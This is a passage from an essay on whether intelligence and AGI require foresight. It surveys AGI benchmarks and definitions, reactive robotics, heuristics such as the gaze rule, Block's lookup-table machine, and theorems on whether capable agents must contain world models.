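However, the program that stored both points simply kept everything, which took no foresight. A learner with limited memory has to choose what to keep, but it could choose by curiosity, which Chollet says often drives children to learn things they don't yet need. A curious child needn't know what the knowledge will be for.

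Choosing what to try is a better case for foresight. Suppose a cable 1,024 metres long has a single fault, and each test shows whether the fault lies before or after a chosen point. Testing the middle of the remaining stretch each time finds the faulty metre in 10 tests, while testing metre by metre from one end takes about 512 on average. Someone can discover the better method by looking one step ahead and asking what each possible test would reveal. But an electrician who was taught always to test the middle does equally well without looking ahead.

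Chollet's formula also doesn't score the better method higher, because it counts the relevant information a learner receives, and both methods supply the same 10 bits. He treats savings of time, energy and risk as separate kinds of efficiency that could be added to the definition. A learner also doesn't have to choose its own lessons. A teacher can choose them, and then the foresight is the teacher's. The reply therefore works best against Bennett. A scientist often has no teacher or standard method, and has to work out what an experiment would show before spending a year on it.

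### The general factor

Definitions based on a range of abilities owe much to the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern across nearly all mental tests. A single number for each person, called the *general factor* or g, accounts for much of this pattern.

In the simplest model, each test has a *loading*, which is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for mental arithmetic, the correlations are 0.56 between vocabulary and puzzles, 0.48 between vocabulary and arithmetic, and 0.42 between puzzles and arithmetic. Researchers start with the observed correlations and estimate the loadings that would best explain them.

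The general factor describes how people differ but not why. Those differences might come from planning, but they might also come from mental speed, memory, schooling or several abilities that develop together. The factor's meaning also depends on who or what takes the tests. Among AI systems, many abilities improve with the computing power used in pretraining, so their general factor may mostly reflect the scale of training.

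The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is the most widely used classification of human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes its three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard list has 16 broad abilities, including reasoning about new problems, short-term memory, reaction time and smell. Planning isn't on the list, and some people with high test scores plan badly.

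### Ten components and one point for planning

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this map into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It leaves out bodily abilities such as touch and movement, and divides the rest into ten components worth 10% each. A system earns points on tasks adapted from human tests, and a score of 100% means AGI.

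| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

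Planning is worth 1% of the total score and is part of on-the-spot reasoning. That category also includes induction, worth 4%, deduction and understanding other minds, worth 2% each, and adapting to unstated rules, worth 1%. The sample planning task asks for a 14-day trip with 7 days in Reykjavik, 4 in London and 5 in Bucharest. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and there are no direct flights between Reykjavik and Bucharest. The answer is to start in Reykjavik, fly to London on day 7 and fly to Bucharest on day 10, with each travel day counting for both cities. GPT-5 got the full 1% for planning, and GPT-4 got 0%.

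Planning counts directly for only 1% of the score, but a system that couldn't plan at all would probably lose more than that. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the components depend on one another, and solving a hard mathematics problem or writing a well-organised essay also takes some planning. They also say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, made to reward breadth. Even so, their scheme gives continual learning much more weight than planning. Storing new long-term memories counts for 10% of the score, and both models scored zero on it.

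*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores because exceptional strength in one component can then hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. One alternative is to multiply the ten component scores and take the tenth root, which would reduce GPT-5's total to zero. But this method would barely penalize a system that couldn't plan. If the system had full marks for everything else, it would score 9 out of 10 for reasoning, and its total would still be 99%.

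### DeepMind's levels and faculties

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately for breadth and performance. Its performance levels run from "emerging" (roughly equal to an unskilled person), through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman" (better than everyone). It classes the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. It does not separately require planning, but it treats the ability to learn new tasks as necessary for generality.

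*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes a human baseline for the comparison. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same private tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then report the percentage of those people the system beat on each faculty. The paper illustrates the method with three imaginary systems and gives no results for real ones.

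Planning is one of six executive functions, alongside setting goals, inhibiting habitual responses, switching between tasks, resolving conflicts and holding information in working memory. Burnell and colleagues describe planning as forming sequences of future actions to achieve a goal, usually by building and pruning a tree of decisions. If evaluators averaged the six scores, a system that scored 90 out of 100 on the other five and zero on planning would still average 75. But Burnell and colleagues say problem solving relies heavily on planning, so the weakness would probably lower the system's problem-solving score too.

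Burnell and colleagues give planning a larger place than Hendrycks and colleagues do, because they expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks. They add that researchers still have to demonstrate such links between faculties and real-world performance. They judge only what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system that produced good plans from memory would pass. Shane Legg, who helped define universal intelligence without reference to people, is a co-author of the paper.

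### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era" and, speaking for himself, said "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test.

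The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests that others had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to DeepMind's levels. It found no generally accepted test. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed tests, and the evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, but the organisation that runs the test had warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up. They had proposed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

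The AGI Society also asked what counts as one system. Within days of these claims, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and check it. A company's models may therefore together cover a range of abilities that no single model has.

Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that researchers' views on AGI depended on which kind of definition they favoured. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who judges generality by breadth, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. They were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but only at arithmetic. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, focuses on learning, and thinks a truly intelligent system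 would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better.

Bach's objection resembles Chollet's, but Chollet's formula is less strict because it penalizes built-in knowledge only to the extent that the knowledge helps with the task at hand. Training on the whole internet therefore does little to lower a model's score on a task unlike anything on the internet. If the model learns such a task from a few examples, it scores well.

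Burnell and colleagues recount that Legg suggested the term AGI in 2001 for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. The book's description of AGI combined breadth with learning. Systems had to solve a variety of problems and learn to solve new ones that they hadn't known about when they were created. Goertzel told Musser that Astra speeds up his work but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. A creative spark is a higher standard than the book's, since plenty of people solve new problems without much of one.

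### The typical person and Einstein

Two of DeepMind's founders have set very different standards for AGI. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

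Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have met Legg's criterion and failed Hassabis's test, and a system could do the same. A system could also pass the test without meeting the criterion if it was brilliant at physics but couldn't follow a conversation. The test samples one rare ability, so it can't establish the full range that Hassabis requires. Its advantage is that it controls what the system knows, much as Chollet recommends, but this would be difficult in practice. A single later textbook in the training data could reveal the answer. There is also far less text from before 1912 than today's models learn from, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training text.

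People typically plan their days, money and journeys, so an agent without the foresight to plan would fall short of Minimal AGI. It might still pass Hassabis's test, which depends only on the finished theory. Einstein spent eight years on general relativity, choosing which ideas to pursue and abandoning several, but a machine might instead generate millions of theories and check each one against the known orbit of Mercury, without planning its research.

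## The case that intelligence does not need foresight

A machine that found general relativity by testing millions of theories would have done so without planning its research. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that most intelligent behaviour involves no planning either. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot has little use for a central model of its surroundings, because it can look around whenever it needs to know something. Most robots of the time sensed a scene, modelled it, made a plan and only then moved. Brooks wanted to connect sensing directly to movement.

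### Robots built in layers

Brooks built his robots in layers. Each layer linked sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour of its own, and he got one layer working before he added the next. His robot Allen had a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by echoes, and three layers:

1. *Avoid.* Every echo counts as a push away from the object that caused it, and nearer objects push harder. The robot adds up the pushes and moves in the resulting direction. If something is straight ahead, it stops.
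2. *Wander.* About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction. The robot treats that direction as a pull and adds it to the pushes, so it heads roughly that way while steering around the furniture.
3. *Explore.* When the robot is idle, this layer looks for open space in the distance, switches off wandering and supplies a pull towards the space it has found. The bottom layer still makes the robot swerve around obstacles, so the top layer keeps track of how far it has strayed and corrects its heading.

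Suppose someone steps in front of the robot as it crosses an office. The push from ahead becomes strong, and the robot stops and turns aside. Once the person is behind it, the pull from the top layer brings it back on course. The robot never predicted where the person would go or compared two routes, though an onlooker might think it foresaw a collision and planned a detour. The exploring layer does remember a target, so the robot does more than react to the present scene, but remembering a target is well short of foresight.

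By 1991 several such robots were working unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce insects and far less time to get from the first primates to people who write. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. This is weak evidence, because how long an evolutionary step takes depends on much besides its difficulty.

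Kirsh (1991), replying to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, uses the jigsaw puzzle as an example of a human activity that suits this approach. The shape of a gap determines whether a piece fits, and a correctly placed piece never spoils a later move, so the player has to look closely but has no reason to plan ahead.

### Catching a ball

According to Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, a player can catch a high ball without forecasting where it will land. Once the ball is high in the air, the player looks at it, starts running, and adjusts their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This rule, the *gaze heuristic*, is much simpler than calculating the ball's path. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations", but Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that there is no evidence of such calculations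 in the brain.

This works because a constant angle fixes the ratio between the ball's height above the player's eyes and its horizontal distance from the player. If the ball is 20 metres up and 20 metres away, the player looks up at 45 degrees. To keep that angle, the player must be 10 metres away when the ball is 10 metres up, and 1 metre away when it is 1 metre up. When the ball reaches eye level, the distance is zero, so the player can catch it. The player does not need to estimate wind, spin or air resistance, or know in advance where the ball will land. Bats, birds and dragonflies also keep a constant angle to their prey, as do dogs chasing a Frisbee.

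Ball catching has become a test case for a larger question about intelligence. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) describes a 50-year debate between people who think intelligent decisions rest on predictive models and people who think simple rules of thumb work better.

A recent experiment favours prediction. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) had people chase virtual balls launched from 40 metres away, and made gravity 10% stronger or weaker than normal on some throws. Somebody who forecasts the landing point by assuming normal gravity will run a different path from somebody who follows a rule about visual angles alone. The paths of the 11 people analysed fitted a model that keeps updating a forecast as the player runs. However, the ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and the researchers told participants to head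 for where they thought it would land, so the task encouraged forecasting.

Watching people run in normal gravity can't easily show whether they predict the ball's path or follow the gaze heuristic. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a simulated catcher that uses its uncertain beliefs about the ball's position to calculate the best way to run. Its movements obey all the gaze rules researchers have proposed, although it never measures the angles. People may therefore be predicting even when they appear to follow the gaze heuristic. But the geometry shows that a catcher could succeed without a forecast, which is enough to support Brooks's argument.

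### When one reason beats many

Gigerenzer and Brighton also argue that simple rules can be more accurate than complex models, as well as quicker. Their main example is *take-the-best*, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which city has more people. You rank the clues by how often each has been right, go down the list until one favours a city, then choose that city and ignore the remaining clues. For example, if the first clue that separates the cities is that only one has a football team in the top league, you pick that one.

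Researchers compared the take-the-best rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue its own weight. They used 20 data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates, fitting each method to half the data and testing it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best predicted the second half better. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression.

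The explanation lies in how prediction errors arise:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average answer, over many possible samples of data, lies from the truth. Variance is how much its answer changes from one sample to the next, and noise is whatever nobody could predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days, using polynomials, whose degree limits how often the curve can bend. Curves of higher degree matched those 30 days better, but a curve of degree 4 best predicted the other days, because curves with more bends also followed random variation in the sample. A simple rule has some bias but much less variance, which helps it predict better when data are scarce.

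With enough data, a complex method may outperform a simple one, and in an artificial test with unrelated clues, take-the-best did worse than a more elaborate version of itself. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept this because they hold that a rule's success depends on how well it fits its environment.

More fundamentally, take-the-best is itself a way of predicting, so its success is evidence against complicated models but not against prediction. A planner could even use it to forecast the results of each action. In *Embodied Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (2021) criticizes economic theories that assume "perfect foresight of all future events". He cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought it ridiculous to apply such a theory even to planning a picnic, because nobody can list everything that might happen. But people still use limited foresight to plan picnics, such as when they pack an umbrella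 in case it rains.

### What planning costs

A planner with 10 possible actions at each of six steps has a million sequences to compare, and its forecasts get less accurate the further ahead it looks. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins everything after it, the chance of a correct forecast over 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance is about 82%. A robot like Allen avoids both problems because it chooses one movement at a time and then senses its surroundings again.

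Planners can reduce both drawbacks, for example by replanning after each action, as in LeCun's design. These drawbacks are therefore a strong argument against planning in detail far into the future, but a much weaker one against looking ahead at all.

Reacting without planning can also require exponential resources. In the 1980s, some AI researchers proposed *universal plans*. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* explains that these plans assign an action to every possible situation, so the agent never has to plan ahead. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) objected that the table of situations and actions must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the task. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ situations, or about a billion. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to observe its situation, then think, and only then act.

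*Penguins Can Make Cake*, a reply, describes a reactive program that efficiently solves a problem Ginsberg had declared infeasible for universal plans. A short rule can sometimes replace a huge table. If 30 cups may each be clean or dirty, there are again about a billion situations, but "wash the nearest dirty cup" covers them all. The argument therefore depends on how many tasks have short rules like this one. Some neural networks now play chess well without searching through possible moves, although chess had seemed an unlikely candidate.

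### Foresight done in advance

A reactive agent may work well because someone else thought ahead. Suppose a robot returns to its charger whenever its battery falls to 20%. The robot does not predict that it would otherwise run out of power, but its designer calculated how much power the longest trip home would take. Kirsh writes that a creature facing a task with distant consequences must either reason about them or be "pre-tuned to the future". In his view, a designer who writes enough reactions to cover every kind of failure has already reasoned about them all and merely hidden the reasoning.

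This objection works against Brooks's robots but not against dragonflies. Natural selection has no foresight, so nobody predicted that keeping a constant angle would catch prey. Insects that happened to chase this way presumably ate better and left more young. Selection on past results alone can produce useful reactions.

But learning from results in this way takes many generations and many failures, and the reactions it produces work only if the future resembles the past. A commuter who reads that a bridge will close tomorrow can take another road on the first morning. A dragonfly can't adapt to an equally large change, though its descendants might. Chollet and Wang would also deny that a fixed reaction is intelligence, however well it works and whatever produced it. On their definitions, the dragonfly has skill without foresight, which falls short of Brooks's claim that intelligence doesn't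 need foresight.

### From jigsaws to making tea

According to Kirsh, an agent can act well on present cues alone only if the scene contains enough information to choose the next action and a reasonable choice now won't cause irreversible trouble later. Jigsaws meet both conditions, but many ordinary tasks don't. A host making tea has to consider how many guests are coming, whether there are enough cups, and whether a full tray will stay balanced on the way to the parlour. The host can then pour and stir by reacting to present cues. Kirsh argues that such cues are also not enough for tasks that depend on what other people will do, or for taking precautions against dangers that aren't yet visible.

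Reactions tuned to one task may also fail on a similar one. Kirsh imagines a robot that recognises a Coke can by a streak of red. It would need different cues for a coffee cup, even though picking up a cup is nearly the same job.

Kirsh reports that Brooks and his colleagues thought perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts, let alone plans. The percentage depends on how one counts, and the remainder may matter more than its size suggests. For example, Kirsh often drives home without thinking about it, but occasionally he has to choose between a coastal road and the highway, so he imagines what each would be like. That brief thought about the future determines his route, even though he drives nearly all of it by reacting.

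Brooks's view has gained better examples since then. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) grant that model-free agents now generalise across a wide range of tasks, and say this largely bears out his view. But they also cite evidence that such agents may learn hidden world models, and they use a theorem of their own to dispute his conclusion for agents that can reliably reach goals several steps away.

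### Block's machine

Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine pushes the case against foresight to its limit, since it would behave exactly like someone who thinks ahead. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, explains how it would work:

1. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which the machine's side makes sense. They might write its replies as one of their aunts would.
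2. A person types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
3. The person answers. The machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The machine's replies would be sensible whatever the person typed, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun deserves the credit. Block compares the machine to a man who seems like a chess genius to anyone who doesn't know that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

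One objection is that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that programmers could build a machine that learns and solves problems for itself, and that its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'.

A more practical objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block estimates that there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what "intelligence" means. His answer holds for the meaning of the word, but a long conversation can still be evidence of intelligence, because a real system that talks sensibly for hours about anything can't be relying on such a table. Short conversations are much less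 reliable evidence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines, briefly fooled people by picking out key words and turning their remarks into questions.

Block argues that adding a requirement to avoid exponential search to a behavioural definition gives up the behavioural position, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine could be detected from its use of language. For instance, it couldn't discuss this morning's news unless somebody had just updated it. Block had already answered that example by pointing out that a castaway who had missed 25 years of news could still be intelligent.

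Block calls the machine unintelligent because it lacks a certain "richness" of processing, not because it never looks ahead. He tentatively connects this richness with general principles of learning and problem solving, and he insists that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be fully intelligent. His argument therefore gives us a reason to look inside a system before judging it, but it doesn't imply that we should look for foresight. It leaves open that an agent could be intelligent if it learned good reactions for itself but never planned.

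## Does general competence require a model of consequences?

An agent that learns good reactions but never plans might handle only a narrow range of tasks. Researchers have tried to prove that handling a wider range requires a model of the consequences of actions. Some of their theorems are weaker than their papers' titles suggest, and one recent result seems to be evidence against the claim.

### The good regulator theorem

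The best-known attempt to show that competence requires a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A *regulator* is anything that keeps a situation steady against disturbances, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. People who design complex regulators often start by modelling the system, and Conant and Ashby set out to prove that this is necessary. They concluded that the brain, as far as it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

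In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state in the same way. If a regulator had two responses to the same state that led to different outcomes, it could make its outcomes less varied by using the response with the more common outcome more often, so it wouldn't be among the most successful. All the responses that a most successful regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

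Conant and Ashby's "model" is this fixed rule from states to responses, which is just a policy. It doesn't have to predict anything. As Richens and colleagues point out, it could even give the same response in every state. Conant and Ashby also concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, although they regard these as unnecessarily complex. Steady outcomes are also not always good. A heating system that held a house at exactly 5 °C all winter would be a perfect regulator by this measure. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any in mathematics Wentworth has seen.

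Conant and Ashby describe something that looks more like foresight. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if somebody blows ice-cold air over the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. A regulator that responds to causes in this way can in principle keep the outcome perfectly steady, which is impossible for one that responds only to errors. But a fixed reflex from the skin to the muscles would be enough for this, so the cow doesn't need to work out what cold air will do to it.

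### Doorstops and detectives

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that covers every good regulator, but they change what "having a model" means. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once in it. Such an agent has a model in the sense that an observer can treat each of its internal states as a belief about the environment.

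Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C, and its heater is on only when the room is below 23. An observer can read "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 23. The belief changes whenever the thermostat changes state, and it is always true as long as the thermostat is working.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and witness. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that another observer might attribute different ones.

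We can't determine whether competence requires foresight using a definition of "model" so broad that it covers doorstops. A useful theorem has to be about agents that do more than keep things steady, and it has to define a model as more than an observer's interpretation of the agent.

### Reading odds from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many different goals. They count something as a world model only if it gives the probability of each result of each action.

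The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action has fixed odds of leading to each state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals require the agent to complete several sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer, and it should find the engineer if the repair is likely to fail.

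The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *failure rate*, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent, so that on every goal up to depth n

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it chooses. For example, suppose a lever releases a ball with some probability p, which we don't know. We ask the agent to pull the lever ten times and get either at most r balls or more than r balls. Its first move must be to commit to one alternative, by pressing a red button for the first or a blue button for the second.

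Suppose p is 0.3. When r is 2, the chance of getting more than two balls is 62%, so a perfect agent presses blue. When r is 3, the chance of getting at most three is 65%, so it presses red. By raising r from 0 and noting where the agent switches, we can tell that about three pulls in ten release a ball, without pulling the lever or watching anyone else pull it. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete world model derived entirely from the agent's choices.

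### How accurate the model must be

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so its choices reveal p only approximately. Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each pull of the lever adds two sub-goals, one for pulling it and one for the result, and the first move adds another. A goal with 25 pulls therefore has a depth of 51. If p is 0.5 and the agent never falls short of the best possible, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1. With 100 pulls, the depth is 201 and the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.05. Longer goals can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.75 at depth 201 has the same maximum error as a perfect agent at depth 51, 0.1.

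The formula sets a looser standard for rare events. If an action causes a disaster one time in a thousand, the limit at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability. Over 100 tries there is a 90% chance of no disaster, so a perfect agent makes the same bets on the number of disasters as it would if they were impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that agents need to learn only the more common results of their actions, but people often value foresight most for its warnings about rare ones.

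They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Still, the average error in the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. This suggests that, in practice, a model can be recovered from an agent that is good at most deep goals, although one small artificial environment is limited evidence.

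The requirement to do well at every goal is hard to meet. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose based only on their current state and goal. They prove that unless such an agent is perfect, it will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls at each sub-goal compound, as small errors do in a long forecast. For these agents, the formula therefore can't guarantee ever greater accuracy as goals get deeper.

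Lu and colleagues instead give a guarantee for one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular lever, its choices reveal that lever's odds, even if it does badly elsewhere. With 50 pulls, p = 0.5 and no shortfall, the error is at most about 0.01, compared with 0.07 under Richens and colleagues' formula. With a failure rate of 0.1, it is at most about 0.04. But certifying the agent requires comparing its choices with the true odds, so the examiner must already know them. This version fits real agents better, because somebody can shop online reliably if they know what the login and checkout buttons do, even if they are wrong about most of the other links.

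### One step ahead

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about *myopic* agents, which only ever have to bring about a result at the next step. The theorem shows that even a perfect myopic agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probability of any particular result.

Suppose the goal is to be outside at the next step, and the left door opens 90% of the time and the right door 10%. The agent should try the left door, and it should do the same if the figures are 51% and 49%. It has to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely either is to open. The lever is different because a bet on the number of balls depends on the value of p.

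So a jigsaw player who only has to find the next piece that fits needs no world model in this sense, and this is one of the cases where Brooks's approach works best. But the theorem depends on how many goals the agent can handle and how far ahead they lie, not on how it chooses its actions. To handle thousands of different multi-step goals, even a robot that reacts to whatever is in front of it would need the information in a world model.

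### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that sometimes chooses at random still reveals the odds, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would have at least half the best choice's chance of success, whatever the lever's odds, and its choices would reveal nothing about them. Random choices also weaken the guarantee. For p = 0.5 and no shortfall, the error is at most about 0.18 with 25 pulls and 0.07 with 100, compared with 0.1 and 0.05 for an agent that never chooses at random.

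Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. We can ask the agent to choose between two bets on the next few pulls instead of giving it goals that involve counting balls. If a perfect agent would rather bet on one ball than on three empty pulls in a row, then p ≥ (1 − p)³, so p is at least 0.32. If it would also rather bet on two empty pulls in a row than on one ball, then p ≤ (1 − p)², so the two choices together place p between 0.32 and 0.38.

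The theorem extends to hidden states. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. After its first move, it can do no better than wander at random until it has happened to pull the lever often enough, which is sufficient because there is no deadline. It only has to work out which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes acknowledges that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, an agent that could see nothing useful wouldn't need to know the hidden odds.

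Goyal and Yadav avoid part of this oddity in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that an experimenter can repeatedly return the environment and agent to the same point, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe rather than of the hidden states. Allowing restarts from a nearby point adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of trials needed. A model of future observations is also closer to what people usually mean by foresight, since a sailor can foresee rain without knowing the state of every cloud.

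### An agent that predicts only its reward

Until recently, every agent with a proof of near-perfect performance across very general environments relied on a world model, as AIXI does. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe one that doesn't. They call it AIQI, and it chooses its actions as follows:

1. For each available action, predict the total reward over the next H steps, counting later rewards for less. The prediction is a weighted average over many rival predictors, much as in Solomonoff's method, but these predictors forecast AIQI's own reward instead of its next observation.
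2. Take the action with the highest prediction, or occasionally a random one.
3. Once H steps have passed, compare the reward that actually came with what each predictor forecast, and give more weight to those that did well.

AIQI doesn't predict what state an action will lead to or what it might do afterwards. Kim and Lee write that it "doesn't simulate the environment or plan for the future". They nevertheless prove that in the long run it can get as close as you like to the best possible expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, AIQI can get within 0.1 of the best by predicting reward over 66 steps, rounding its predictions down to the nearest thousandth and acting at random once in every 1,000 steps.

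The proof's main assumption is that AIQI's predictors include the true one. This condition is awkward to meet because the reward depends on AIQI's own actions. Kim and Lee can meet it with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that also lets idealised agents predict one another.

The guarantee is also limited because it compares AIQI only with the best that is still possible from its current situation. If a random action has destroyed most of the reward AIQI could have earned, AIQI can still satisfy the theorem by making the best of what remains. The theorem also doesn't limit how much reward AIQI loses while learning. A planner with a good model could avoid such a damaging action, so the guarantee leaves out one of the main benefits of foresight.

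### The road over the bridge

Without a model, AIQI can miss a larger reward. Suppose a driver can take the main road for a reward of 0.5 or cross a bridge. After the bridge, turning left gives nothing and turning right gives 1. AIQI has records of ten crossings, nine of which ended with a left turn. Without discounting, crossing has earned 0.1 on average, so AIQI takes the main road. A planner with the same records can predict the reward for each turn, so it crosses the bridge and turns right.

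AIQI can correct its mistake through its own experience. Whenever a random action takes it over the bridge, it then turns right because that action has the higher predicted reward. If it averaged past results, nine such crossings would raise the value of the bridge above 0.5. But if it acts at random once in 1,000 steps, and half of its random actions at the junction lead to the bridge, nine crossings would take about 18,000 trips.

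If the records always come from another driver who keeps turning left, AIQI may never correct its estimate of the bridge's value. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can remain well short of the best possible performance when it has to learn from someone else's behaviour, even in environments where another agent could learn to act perfectly from the same records. AIXI does learn to act perfectly in those environments, because it learns where the roads go, while AIQI learns only how valuable the bridge was given the way that driver drove.

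### Predicting one's own actions

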